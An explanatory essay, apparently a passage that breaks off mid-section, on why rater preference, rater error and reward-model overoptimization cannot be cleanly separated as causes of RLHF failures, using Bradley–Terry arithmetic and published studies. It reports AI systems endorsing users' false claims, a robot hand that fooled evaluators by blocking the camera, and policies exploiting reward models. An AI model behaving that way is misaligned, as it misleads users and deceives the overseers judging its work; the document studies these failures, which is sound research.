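# Why rater preference, rater error and reward-model overoptimization are not separable causes of RLHF failures

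## The training pipeline and the three explanations of its failures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people judge its answers more favourably. Developers apply it after the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus (pretraining) and, usually, to imitate a smaller set of human-written answers (supervised fine-tuning). RLHF adds three steps: people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people choose, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

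Models that have gone through this process still misbehave, sometimes by agreeing with users' false claims. For example, a user writing a wedding toast might tell the assistant that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and ask for a line comparing the marriage to it. The assistant writes the line and calls the false claim a lovely fact instead of correcting it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define sycophancy as agreement with a false stance that the user has stated or implied, excluding mistakes the model would make without such prompting. They note that sycophancy often becomes more pronounced after training on human preferences, the stage meant to reduce such problems.

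People usually explain an RLHF failure by saying that the raters wanted the behaviour, that they misjudged it, or that training optimized too hard against an imperfect model of their judgments. Describing the training pipeline in some detail helps make these three explanations precise.

### From comparisons to scores

A rater is anyone whose judgments of model outputs feed into training, whether a paid annotator or a user clicking thumbs up or down. In the standard setup, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and the record of that choice is called a comparison label. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that raters compare answers rather than write them because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to compose an ideal one, and because qualities like tone or harmlessness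 rarely have a single correct answer to imitate.

One example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater chose the longer answer. The label records that choice but not whether the rater made it because of accuracy, caution or length.

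The reward model turns many such labels into scores. It is typically a pretrained language model whose final layer engineers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, and they fit it under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Fitting means finding the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a score has meaning only in comparison with another.

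The formula treats disagreement between raters as chance, although raters often disagree. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) collect agreement rates between 63% and 77% from three well-known projects, and point out that current techniques treat the differences between people as noise. The reward model will also score any answer, and its scores for answers quite unlike the ones that raters compared are extrapolations.

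### Optimizing against the scores

The language model in training is called the policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts it so that its answers earn a high average score from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the answers that the policy produces and averages the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes them than the starting model did. If the two models behave identically, it is zero. The number β is the optimization strength, and a larger β means a weaker penalty and a stronger push towards high scores. (Many papers attach β to the penalty itself, in which case a larger β means the opposite. Liu and colleagues avoid the clash by writing τ for the penalty's weight.)

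Developers add the penalty because they do not trust the reward model on every output. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. Casper and colleagues write that language models trained without the penalty often exploit the reward model crudely, by producing nonsense that scores well.

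In the idealized case the objective has an exact solution. The optimized policy gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In an invented example, 30% of the starting model's answers to the toast prompt endorse the claim about the Moon, and the reward model scores every endorsing answer exactly one point above every correcting one. The share of endorsing answers then rises to 54% at β = 1 and to about 90% at β = 3. Real training uses algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which only approximate this solution, but Shapira and colleagues use the formula to study what stronger optimization does.

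Best-of-n selection produces a similar result without changing the policy. The developer draws n answers to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimization. With the same invented numbers, the developer returns an endorsing answer 76% of the time with four draws and more than 99% of the time with sixteen. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so these figures would be the same even if the endorsing answers scored only a hundredth of a point higher.

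Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, fits the policy to the comparison labels in one stage. Such methods are still prone to overoptimization, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### Three explanations of one bad answer

Calling an answer bad requires a standard, and leaving that standard unstated causes a good deal of confusion. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) is unusually explicit in distinguishing what developers truly want, what human raters approve of under realistic conditions, and what the training signal rewards. In its programming task, a program was correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. The raters had ten minutes, and in a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training signal rewarded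 any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. This signal was a decent imitation of the raters, correlating with their verdicts at 0.59, compared with only 0.49 for actual correctness.

The full set of tests was the reference standard there, the specified judgment that determines whether outputs count as good or bad. The standard could equally be the judgment of an expert panel, or of the same raters after more study. Fixing a standard makes the three explanations fairly precise.

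According to the rater preference explanation, raters chose answers that endorse false claims because they wanted such answers and would stand by the choice. The rater of the wedding toast knows that nobody can see the Wall from the Moon, but she thinks a correction would spoil the toast. On this account the pipeline worked, because the label recorded her wish, the reward model learned it and the policy now satisfies it. Anyone who calls the result a failure is applying a standard other than hers, perhaps a fact-checker's. The natural remedy is to choose other raters or give them other instructions.

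The rater-error explanation puts the fault in the label, which departs from the reference standard because the rater missed, misread or misjudged something. For example, a rater who has heard the claim about the Wall since childhood may mark down the answer that corrects it. Random mistakes would largely cancel over many labels, but a popular misconception pushes labels in one direction, so the errors it causes do not average out. Raters will not necessarily expose such errors by disagreeing with one another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that strain may shift raters who work under the same conditions in the same direction, and quality checks based on agreement would then miss the bias. The obvious remedies are more time, better tools or more expert raters, but they have limits. Casper and colleagues cite a study of summarization in which human evaluators missed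 over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time.

The overoptimization explanation places the fault later in the pipeline, where further optimization raises the reward model's score but lowers quality by the reference standard. For example, raters might mostly prefer polite corrections to endorsements, and the reward model might learn this but also learn to score warmth highly in general. Training could then shift the policy towards gushing endorsements unlike anything the raters compared, and the reward model, extrapolating, would give them very high scores. Lambert writes that quality typically improves and then declines while the policy's reward-model score keeps rising. Developers who accept this explanation will use a smaller β, stop training earlier, or collect fresh labels on the policy's current answers.

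All three explanations can lead to the same output, and the best-known evidence about sycophancy does not distinguish between them either. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers matching a user's views. This makes the labels a likely contributor. But raters who enjoy agreement and raters who miss the falsehood would both produce that pattern, and it does not show how much optimization then adds. Pretraining is a further source of failures, since Casper and colleagues report that sycophancy also appears in models that have had no RLHF and that biases in the starting model can persist through it.

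### Where the three-way diagnosis comes from

A compact version of the three explanations appeared in 2023 in an online forum discussion of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a post from that year by the research organisation FAR AI. The post argues that many alignment plans rely on helper systems to train or check a main system, and that the main system will exploit the helpers' weaknesses. In RLHF the helper is the reward model, and the post rates the risk of exploitation as high. One participant in the discussion wrote that if RLHF fails, one of three things must have happened: human labelers rewarded the wrong thing, for instance because the model fooled them; the reward model failed to predict the labelers' judgment; or reinforcement learning produced a capable policy that pursues something other than the reward model's score. The participant found all three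 plausible and saw no particular reason to worry about one much more than another.

This classification resembles the diagnosis above but divides the failures differently. "Labelers rewarded the wrong thing" covers both the rater who wanted the agreeable toast and the rater who believed the claim about the Moon. Overoptimization overlaps with the mispredicting reward model, but misprediction does no harm until the policy starts producing the answers that the reward model gets wrong. A policy that pursues some other goal can be a problem even when every reward in training was correct.

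The participants also disagreed about terms. Another participant replied that they typically used "reward hacking" for cases where labelers reward the wrong thing, and would describe a reward model that mispredicts as having poor sample efficiency, meaning that it needs too many labels to become accurate. The first participant used the terms in nearly the opposite way, reasoning that the reward model supplies the reward during training and humans only supply data for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to models that exploit imperfections in learned reward signals without fulfilling the intent of the task, which covers both cases. Two people can therefore agree that a failure was reward hacking while blaming different parts of the pipeline.

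The disagreement in this exchange affects which research to prioritize. The participant who preferred "sample efficiency" thought that reward-model failures would be benign, show up early and attract commercial effort to fix them. On that view, safety researchers should work on the problem of models fooling labelers. Someone who blames the reward model would instead fund work on making it robust.

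The survey by Casper and colleagues, also from 2023, is the fuller source. It sorts the problems of RLHF by pipeline stage: obtaining human feedback, fitting the reward model and training the policy. A separate heading covers difficulties that arise from training the reward model and policy together. The survey includes all three explanations. It lists raters who pursue the wrong goals and raters who cannot judge well under separate headings within human feedback. It places reward hacking under the reward model and the difficulty of detecting overoptimization under joint training.

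Sycophancy, however, appears in several places in the survey. It is listed under raters with harmful biases, as a model pandering to what they think, under the ways that models can mislead raters, and under the policy, as an example of a trained system seeking influence over the people it talks to. Knowing that a model is sycophantic is therefore not enough to identify which stage of the pipeline failed. The survey also leaves unclear how far RLHF causes sycophancy at all.

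Lambert divides the errors differently, into approximation error (the reward model cannot represent the preferences), estimation error (it overfits the labels it has) and optimization error in training the policy, and calls it an open research question which types of error produce which failures. Shapira and colleagues say that earlier work on sycophancy is mostly observational and often leaves unclear whether the learned reward, the optimization algorithm or their interaction makes sycophancy increase.

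### What it would take for the causes to be separable

A mechanic who blames the alternator implies that the battery is fine, that she can replace the alternator without touching the battery, and that replacing it will fix the car. Rater preference, rater error and overoptimization would have to meet three requirements to support that kind of diagnosis.

Diagnoses of RLHF failures often do not single out one cause. If rater preference, rater error and reward-model overoptimization were separable, each failure would have exactly one of them as its cause, and a sufficiently well-informed investigator could say which. Shapira and colleagues mention public reports that attribute worsened behaviour to overweighting short-term preference signals in training. "Short-term" suggests that users liked something they would not endorse later, and "overweighting" suggests that training gave it too much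 weight, so the diagnosis points to two causes.

If the three causes are separable, it must also be possible to change each one without changing the others. Giving raters more time should reduce rater error without changing what raters want or how exploitable the reward model is. Lowering β should change how far the policy moves without changing what raters get wrong.

Finally, the shares must add up to the whole. In the invented example above, training at β = 1 raised the rate of agreement with the false claim from 30% to 54%. If the causes are separable in this sense, that 24-percentage-point increase is the sum of one share due to rater preference, one due to rater error and one due to overoptimization. Correcting the raters' errors would then remove exactly the share due to error, at any optimization strength.

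Causes can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a firefighter can cut off a fire's fuel or its oxygen separately, but the fire can't be divided into a percentage due to each, because it needs both.

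## How systematic rater errors become the reward model's preferences

Rater error and rater preference first merge when the reward model is fitted, as a short calculation with the Bradley–Terry model shows.

### The score difference equals the log-odds of the choice

Return to the wedding toast, with one answer that endorses the claim about the Moon and one that corrects it. Suppose a very large number of raters compare the two, and a fraction q of them choose the endorsing answer. The reward model gives the endorsing answer a lead of d points, which may be negative. The Bradley–Terry formula, written σ(d) for short, turns that lead into a predicted chance that a rater chooses it. Developers fit d by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each rater's actual choice, averaged over the labels:

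loss(d) = −q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − q. If the model predicts fewer endorsing choices than the raters made, raising d lowers the loss, and if it predicts more, lowering d does. The minimum lies where the prediction matches the raters exactly, at σ(d) = q. Solving for d gives

d = ln(q / (1 − q))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the choice. If raters pick the endorsing answer 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the lead is ln 1.5, or about 0.405 points. At 75% the lead is 1.10 points, at 90% it is 2.20, and at 99% it is 4.60.

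The formula's only information about the raters is q. Some of the 60% may have enjoyed the compliment, some may have believed the claim, and some may not have read past the first line. Any mix of reasons that produces 60% gives the same 0.405-point lead, which optimization can then amplify.

The exact result requires unlimited labels and a well-specified model, meaning that a single set of scores can reproduce every choice rate. For example, if raters choose A over B at odds of 1.5 to 1, and B over C at the same odds, they must choose A over C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. Real raters may not do so, and a real reward model also shares its parameters across many pairs, so it fits each pair only approximately. But the approximate fit is a compromise between choice rates, and there is no reason to expect it to be closer to the truth than an exact fit would be.

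A reward model that fits the labels better therefore copies the error more exactly. Suppose well-informed raters would have picked the endorsing answer only 20% of the time. A reward model that captured their judgment would score that answer 1.39 points below the other. On the labels actually collected, its loss would be 1.05, compared with 0.67 for a model that reproduces the 60%. It would also match only 40% of new labels from the same raters, while the other model would match 60%. A developer who compared the two on these measures would discard the model that captured the well-informed judgment about the Moon.

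### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Some errors disappear as labels accumulate. If raters favor neither answer, the share choosing the endorsing answer in a sample of 100 labels will typically differ from 50% by about five percentage points, enough to create a spurious reward lead of 0.2 points. With 10,000 labels, the typical difference is half a percentage point.

Careless clicks have a slightly different effect. Suppose raters would choose the correction 80% of the time, but one click in ten lands on the answer they did not intend. The recorded share is then 74%, and the correction's lead shrinks from 1.39 points to 1.05. Collecting more labels does not reverse this loss, but the correction still comes out ahead as long as fewer than half of the clicks are mistaken.

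Collecting more labels averages out random errors but does not remove a consistent lean in one direction. Suppose a popular misconception raises the share of labels favoring the answer that endorses it from 50% to 53%. In 100 labels, the shift is too small to distinguish from chance. In 10,000 labels, it is six times the typical sampling error, and the reward model will reliably learn to score that answer about 0.12 points higher.

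Discarding labels that raters disagree on can make matters worse, because it keeps the most widely shared mistakes. If two raters each independently pick the answer that endorses a misconception 60% of the time, they agree on 52% of comparisons. If the misconception is so common that each picks that answer 95% of the time, they agree on about 90%.

The strain hypothesis in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* is that raters under strain share a lean of this kind, towards answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation. In the paper's illustrative example, raters make 20% of the labels under strain, and strain moves their choices by 15 percentage points, which gives the three-point shift in the overall share described above.

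The paper also calculates the effect of clustering. A thousand raters working in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Clustering makes the bias harder to estimate but does not change its size. A test on held-out labels from the same strained raters would not reveal the bias either.

Nobody has tested the hypothesis yet. The public evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from preference ranking. The most direct prediction is that raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their cumulative exposure to distressing material. Testing this would require rater-level records that companies do not publish. The paper's planned pilot study would only check whether its measures of validating language are reliable. The arithmetic holds for any bias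 that raters share, whether or not strain causes it.

### What raters could not see and what they did not check

A clear early case of a system learning from rater error involved a simulated robot hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems on people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour, with feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

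If evaluators cannot tell a real grasp from a staged one, they will choose each about half the time, and by the log-odds result both get the same score. Consistent with this explanation, the researchers' remedy was to add thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This changed what people could see rather than how the system learned from them. OpenAI gives no figures for how often evaluators were wrong, so the case shows that the mechanism is real but not how common it is.

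Two years later, a language model learned something similar, even though its raters could in principle have checked everything. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of GPT-2 trained to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 labels in which a person picked the best of four summaries. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They also preferred a crude baseline, the first three sentences of the text, to the human-written summaries for 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles.

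Labelers may have favored copying without making any mistake, because they had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, and a copied sentence is usually true to its source. Ziegler and colleagues judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying model to be accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. But they point out that this does not explain why labelers ranked copied text above human-written summaries. They suspect that many labelers checked for copying as a fast way to confirm accuracy, and they describe a mismatch between the quality the researchers wanted and what labelers evaluated. I find this plausible, but they did not observe labelers at work.

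Whether the labelers erred depends on the standard used to judge them. A labeler who rewarded an accurate copy followed the written instructions but not the developers' idea of a good summary. Her label is the same under either standard, so the reward model learns the same score from it.

Collecting fresh labels, a natural remedy for overoptimization, did not prevent the copying. Ziegler and colleagues gathered labels on the model's current summaries throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times, but the same labelers applied the same criteria. The researchers also warn that a model's success with the labelers who supplied its training data shows only that it fits those labelers. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's next summarization project put a lot of effort into data quality and hired a few contractors to make the comparisons instead of using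 crowdworkers.

### How strongly agreement predicts raters' choices

Unlike these two cases, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much weight a particular error, favoring agreement with the user, carries in a large set of labels. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human choices published by Anthropic and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matches the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts the rater's choice from these features. This is a Bradley–Terry model in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, so each weight is a contribution to the log-odds that the rater chooses that answer.

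The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Between two otherwise equal answers, an effect of that size would correspond to a reward difference of about 0.24. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen.

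A newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the effect varies considerably between datasets. It used a language model to grade how far answers in three datasets validated the user's claims, and the grades matched those of human graders on about 92% of test cases. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the toast example. The figure is also 59% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but only 52% for Community Alignment, which draws annotators from five countries. These comparisons do not control for other features.

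Much of that agreement was also appropriate because the user was right. Invalid claims are more informative. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in the Anthropic data and slightly negative in Community Alignment. The task may explain part of the difference, since voters on a public site may simply pick the answer they like, while annotators in a study of values may judge more deliberately. Reward models therefore do not all inherit the same human bias towards agreement.

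Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that a reward model may overrate endorsements of false claims even when no rater has made a mistake, which would make the cause harder to diagnose. If most of the claims in a dataset are valid, raters may reward agreement for good reasons, and the reward model may still learn to favour agreement in general.

### Biases in current reward models

The 2017 and 2019 experiments used systems that are now very old, and the label studies examine data rather than the reward models trained on it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models directly. The largest have 8 billion parameters, and one of them led a public leaderboard for reward models at the time.

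Their test separates sycophancy from lack of knowledge. For each reward model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The best of the five models favoured the wrong answer on 24% of these questions, and the worst on 63%. The rate should have been zero, because each model had already ranked the correct answer first.

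Hedging lowered scores too. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated outright than when it was hedged.

The results for length show that developers who try to correct a known bias can end up with the opposite one. An older model rewarded long answers, a common complaint about reward models. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, favored short answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

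Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length and hedging by finding a direction in the reward model's activations that corresponded to each bias and removing it. This did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks. This suggests that the models represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way.

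These experiments measured reward models, not the people who labelled their training data. A bias could have come from the labels, the pretrained network or the way the reward model generalized. The results are what one would expect if reward models copy rater errors, but they do not establish that the biases came from raters.

### Would a better model learn what the raters meant?

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a far more drastic conclusion from systematic rater error, arguing that an AI that perfectly maximized human raters' feedback would kill them. The argument is item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will be lethal. It starts from the premise that raters' errors are regular and predictable. The best predictor of their answers must then predict the errors as well, so a system that learns the feedback accurately ends up with a wrong description of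 what people want.

The log-odds result supports the claim about learning, but the claim about killing also requires very strong optimization and errors that are very large somewhere. In the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant asks why a reward model that is a little off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. The other replies that being a little off everywhere would be fine, and that the trouble comes from situations where ratings are spectacularly far from what people want.

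We can measure this distinction with the formula. The error in a score difference is the log-odds of the raters' actual choices minus the log-odds of the choices the reference standard would give. If raters choose an answer 53% of the time when the standard would give 50%, the error is 0.12 points. If informed raters would reject an answer 99% of the time but deceived raters choose it 99% of the time, the error is 9.2 points.

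A more hopeful view is that a capable enough model would learn what raters meant despite their mistakes. The first participant in the dialogue wonders whether a trillion varied examples of happy situations might specify a good enough concept of happiness, even though nobody can define it. The other expects an AI to acquire such a concept even without labels, but doubts that training on ratings would make the AI pursue it. On this view, the AI would instead aim at the rating process itself.

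Greater knowledge can make a reward model worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of the prompts contain a false claim that most people recognize as false, and raters choose the correction 90% of the time. The other half contain popular misconceptions, and raters choose the correction only 40% of the time. A crude reward model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of claim fits the average, 65%, and scores every correction 0.62 points above the false answer. A better-informed model that can identify which false claims people tend to believe scores corrections 2.20 points higher than the false answer on the familiar falsehoods and 0.405 points lower on the misconceptions. Its loss is lower, at 0.50 compared with 0.65, but it now gives the false answer the higher score on the prompts where most raters were wrong.

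The hopeful view is more plausible when labels are scarce. If errors are scattered and hard to predict, a model with limited data may find it easier to learn that raters favour accurate answers than to learn every exception. Much therefore depends on whether the errors are regular, as Yudkowsky assumes, and popular misconceptions fit that assumption well. The log-odds result also does not determine how a model will score answers unlike any that raters compared, so a better-informed model might still generalize as the raters would have wanted.

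Measurements by Fein and colleagues give this view limited support. Of two reward models from the same training pipeline and model family, the one with 0.6 billion parameters favoured the user's wrong suggestion on 43% of questions, and the one with 8 billion did so on 24%. Size alone is not enough to prevent the error, since another model with 8 billion parameters reached 58%. The improvement is also ambiguous, because if most raters had favoured the correct answers, a model that copied the raters more exactly would improve in the same way.

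A developer could instead model the raters' errors and subtract them. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, fits a Bradley–Terry model without assuming any knowledge of the rater's systematic bias. It acknowledges that this could lead to poor inferences about preferences and leaves modelling rater irrationality to future work. In the toast example, the correction would lower the endorsing answer's relative score by 1.79 points, from a lead of 0.405 to a deficit of 1.39. To calculate this, the developer must know that informed raters would choose the endorsing answer only 20% of the time, but the labels show only that the actual raters chose it 60% of the time.

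## Why comparison labels cannot tell a preference from an error

In the toast example, 60% of raters chose the endorsing answer, which gave it a lead of 0.405 points. Raters may have judged both answers correctly and preferred agreement by 0.405 points. Or they may have preferred accuracy by 0.405 points, which put the endorsing answer behind the correction, but a misjudgment, such as believing the claim, added 0.811 points to the endorsing answer's score. Its lead is again 0.405, apart from rounding, so both readings predict that 60% of raters choose it. They also make the same prediction for every further label on this pair.

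The two readings imply opposite rewards. If 30% of the starting model's answers endorse the claim, training on the agreement reading at β = 1 raises the share to 39%, and training on the misjudgment reading lowers it to 22%. At β = 3, the shares are 59% and 11%.

Let v be the lead that raters' actual wishes would give the endorsing answer, and let b be the amount their misjudgment adds. The labels determine only the sum v + b, so many other combinations of preference and error fit them equally well. Labels on other prompts do not help by themselves, because each new pair of answers adds one equation and two unknowns. Standard RLHF gets a single solution by setting b to zero everywhere.

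### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her behaviour, meaning what she does in every possible situation. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

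Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's behaviour completely, so the problem cannot be a lack of data. They show that every reward function is compatible with every behaviour. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question. A rater with such a planner would have clicked the same answers whatever she wanted.

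An AI that tries to serve someone without assuming anything about her planner can therefore do very badly. Whatever it does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function compatible with her behavior.

Any set of observations fits infinitely many hypotheses, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Most of the paper is about why this rule does not justify dismissing the planner in the proof as absurd.

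### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They construct three pairs that are compatible with any given behaviour:

- a person who wants nothing, with a reward of zero for everything and a planner that always produces the observed behaviour
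- a perfectly rational person who wants exactly what she does, with a reward of 1 for the action she takes in each situation, 0 for any other action, and a planner that picks the highest immediate reward
- a perfectly anti-rational person, with a reward of −1 for the action she takes, 0 for any other, and a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward

In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the whole behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three constructed pairs are close to this minimum because they need only a program for the behaviour and a few extra lines.

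A realistic pair must also specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of additional information. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and a realistic planner would have to include the reason this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite evidence that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, since a precise definition of "realistic" would probably solve the whole problem.

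Their result about opposite goals does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in a realistic pair and have the planner reverse the signs back before it acts, the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account of what someone wants from its exact opposite. In the toast example, raters who prefer the correction by 0.405 points but click as though the scores had the opposite sign will choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time.

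The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because a program's length depends on the language, and someone could design one in which the correct pair of planner and reward function takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann require that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing the signs of both, have short programs. Ordinary languages seem to meet this condition, although "reasonable" has no agreed definition. Occam's razor still fails if it counts a program's running time as well as its length, according to a proof they sketch.

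People reject the idea that raters are perfectly anti-rational because of what they already assume about human wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that they cannot come from behaviour alone. In practice, the misjudgment reading of the toast labels is a bigger problem than the anti-rational rater, because common sense does not rule it out.

### Inferring preferences and biases together

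Someone who smokes every day may wish to quit, and a model could predict every cigarette he smokes without identifying what he values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses this example to motivate a method that assumes a particular model of how people err, then infers their preferences and errors together.

The simulated people walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. They may have false beliefs about which places are open. They may also be inconsistent over time, because they divide the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. Such a person might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. "Naive" people do not foresee these reversals, while "sophisticated" people foresee them and avoid temptation. The algorithm compares many combinations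 of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random noise, and gives more weight to those that make the observed walk more probable.

In one test, a walker went to a donut shop twice and to a vegetarian cafe once, taking a long route to the cafe that avoided passing a donut shop. An algorithm that allowed for inconsistency put the probability that the walker preferred the cafe at 59%. An algorithm without that allowance inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

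The assumption helps because it links errors to circumstances. Temptation depends on how close the donut shop is, so the algorithm must estimate the same few quantities from all the walks and cannot choose a new b for each one to make any preference fit.

The evidence for the algorithm's answer is weak, though. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of seven percentage points, so they may have been evenly split. In another experiment, participants who did not know what the walker believed often explained a similar detour by supposing that the walker had headed for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a few actions often leave several explanations open. They also want an alternative to human judgments as the standard for evaluating such algorithms. An alternative is needed because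 an algorithm that agrees with human judges may simply share their normative assumptions.

### When the model of the bias is wrong

Testing this approach on real people is difficult because nobody has independent access to their reward functions. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that researchers who asked people for their reward functions would still have to interpret the answers, and that a wrong assumption about bias could go unnoticed. They therefore simulated people with known goals and biases, mostly in very small artificial environments.

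Standard RLHF treats raters as noisy. When a person was systematically biased, treating them as noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess about their preferences. An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, an algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise.

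A bias can even make preferences easier to infer if it is modelled accurately. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preferences about speed. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour revealed their preference.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how much errors in the model of a person affect the reward inferred from that person's behaviour. They show that when actions are continuous, even an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the squared error in the inferred reward exceed half its largest possible value. But their example is contrived, since it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset.

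Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging theorem. If the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least a fixed amount as the reward parameters vary, then the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction. They also collected play from ten people in a Moon-landing video game, where the goal to infer was the position of the landing pad. The inferred position was more accurate when the assumed model was closer to the players' behaviour.

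These results support work on better models of raters, but they give little reassurance about the toast labels. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct rater model and the data determine a unique reward, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. They also measure the rater model's error at the true reward, which a developer does not know.

Suppose the misjudgment reading is correct but the developer's model leaves out misjudgment. Given the true lead of −0.405, the model predicts that 40% of raters choose the endorsing answer, when 60% actually do. The KL divergence between the actual and predicted choices is only 0.08, yet the inferred reward has the wrong sign. Because that reward fits the labels perfectly, the developer can't detect the mistake from the fit.

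### Raters who see only part of what happened

If raters see everything relevant and follow the Bradley–Terry model, their choices determine the total reward of each course of action up to a constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) still assumes that raters choose sensibly apart from noise, but lets them see only part of what the AI system did.

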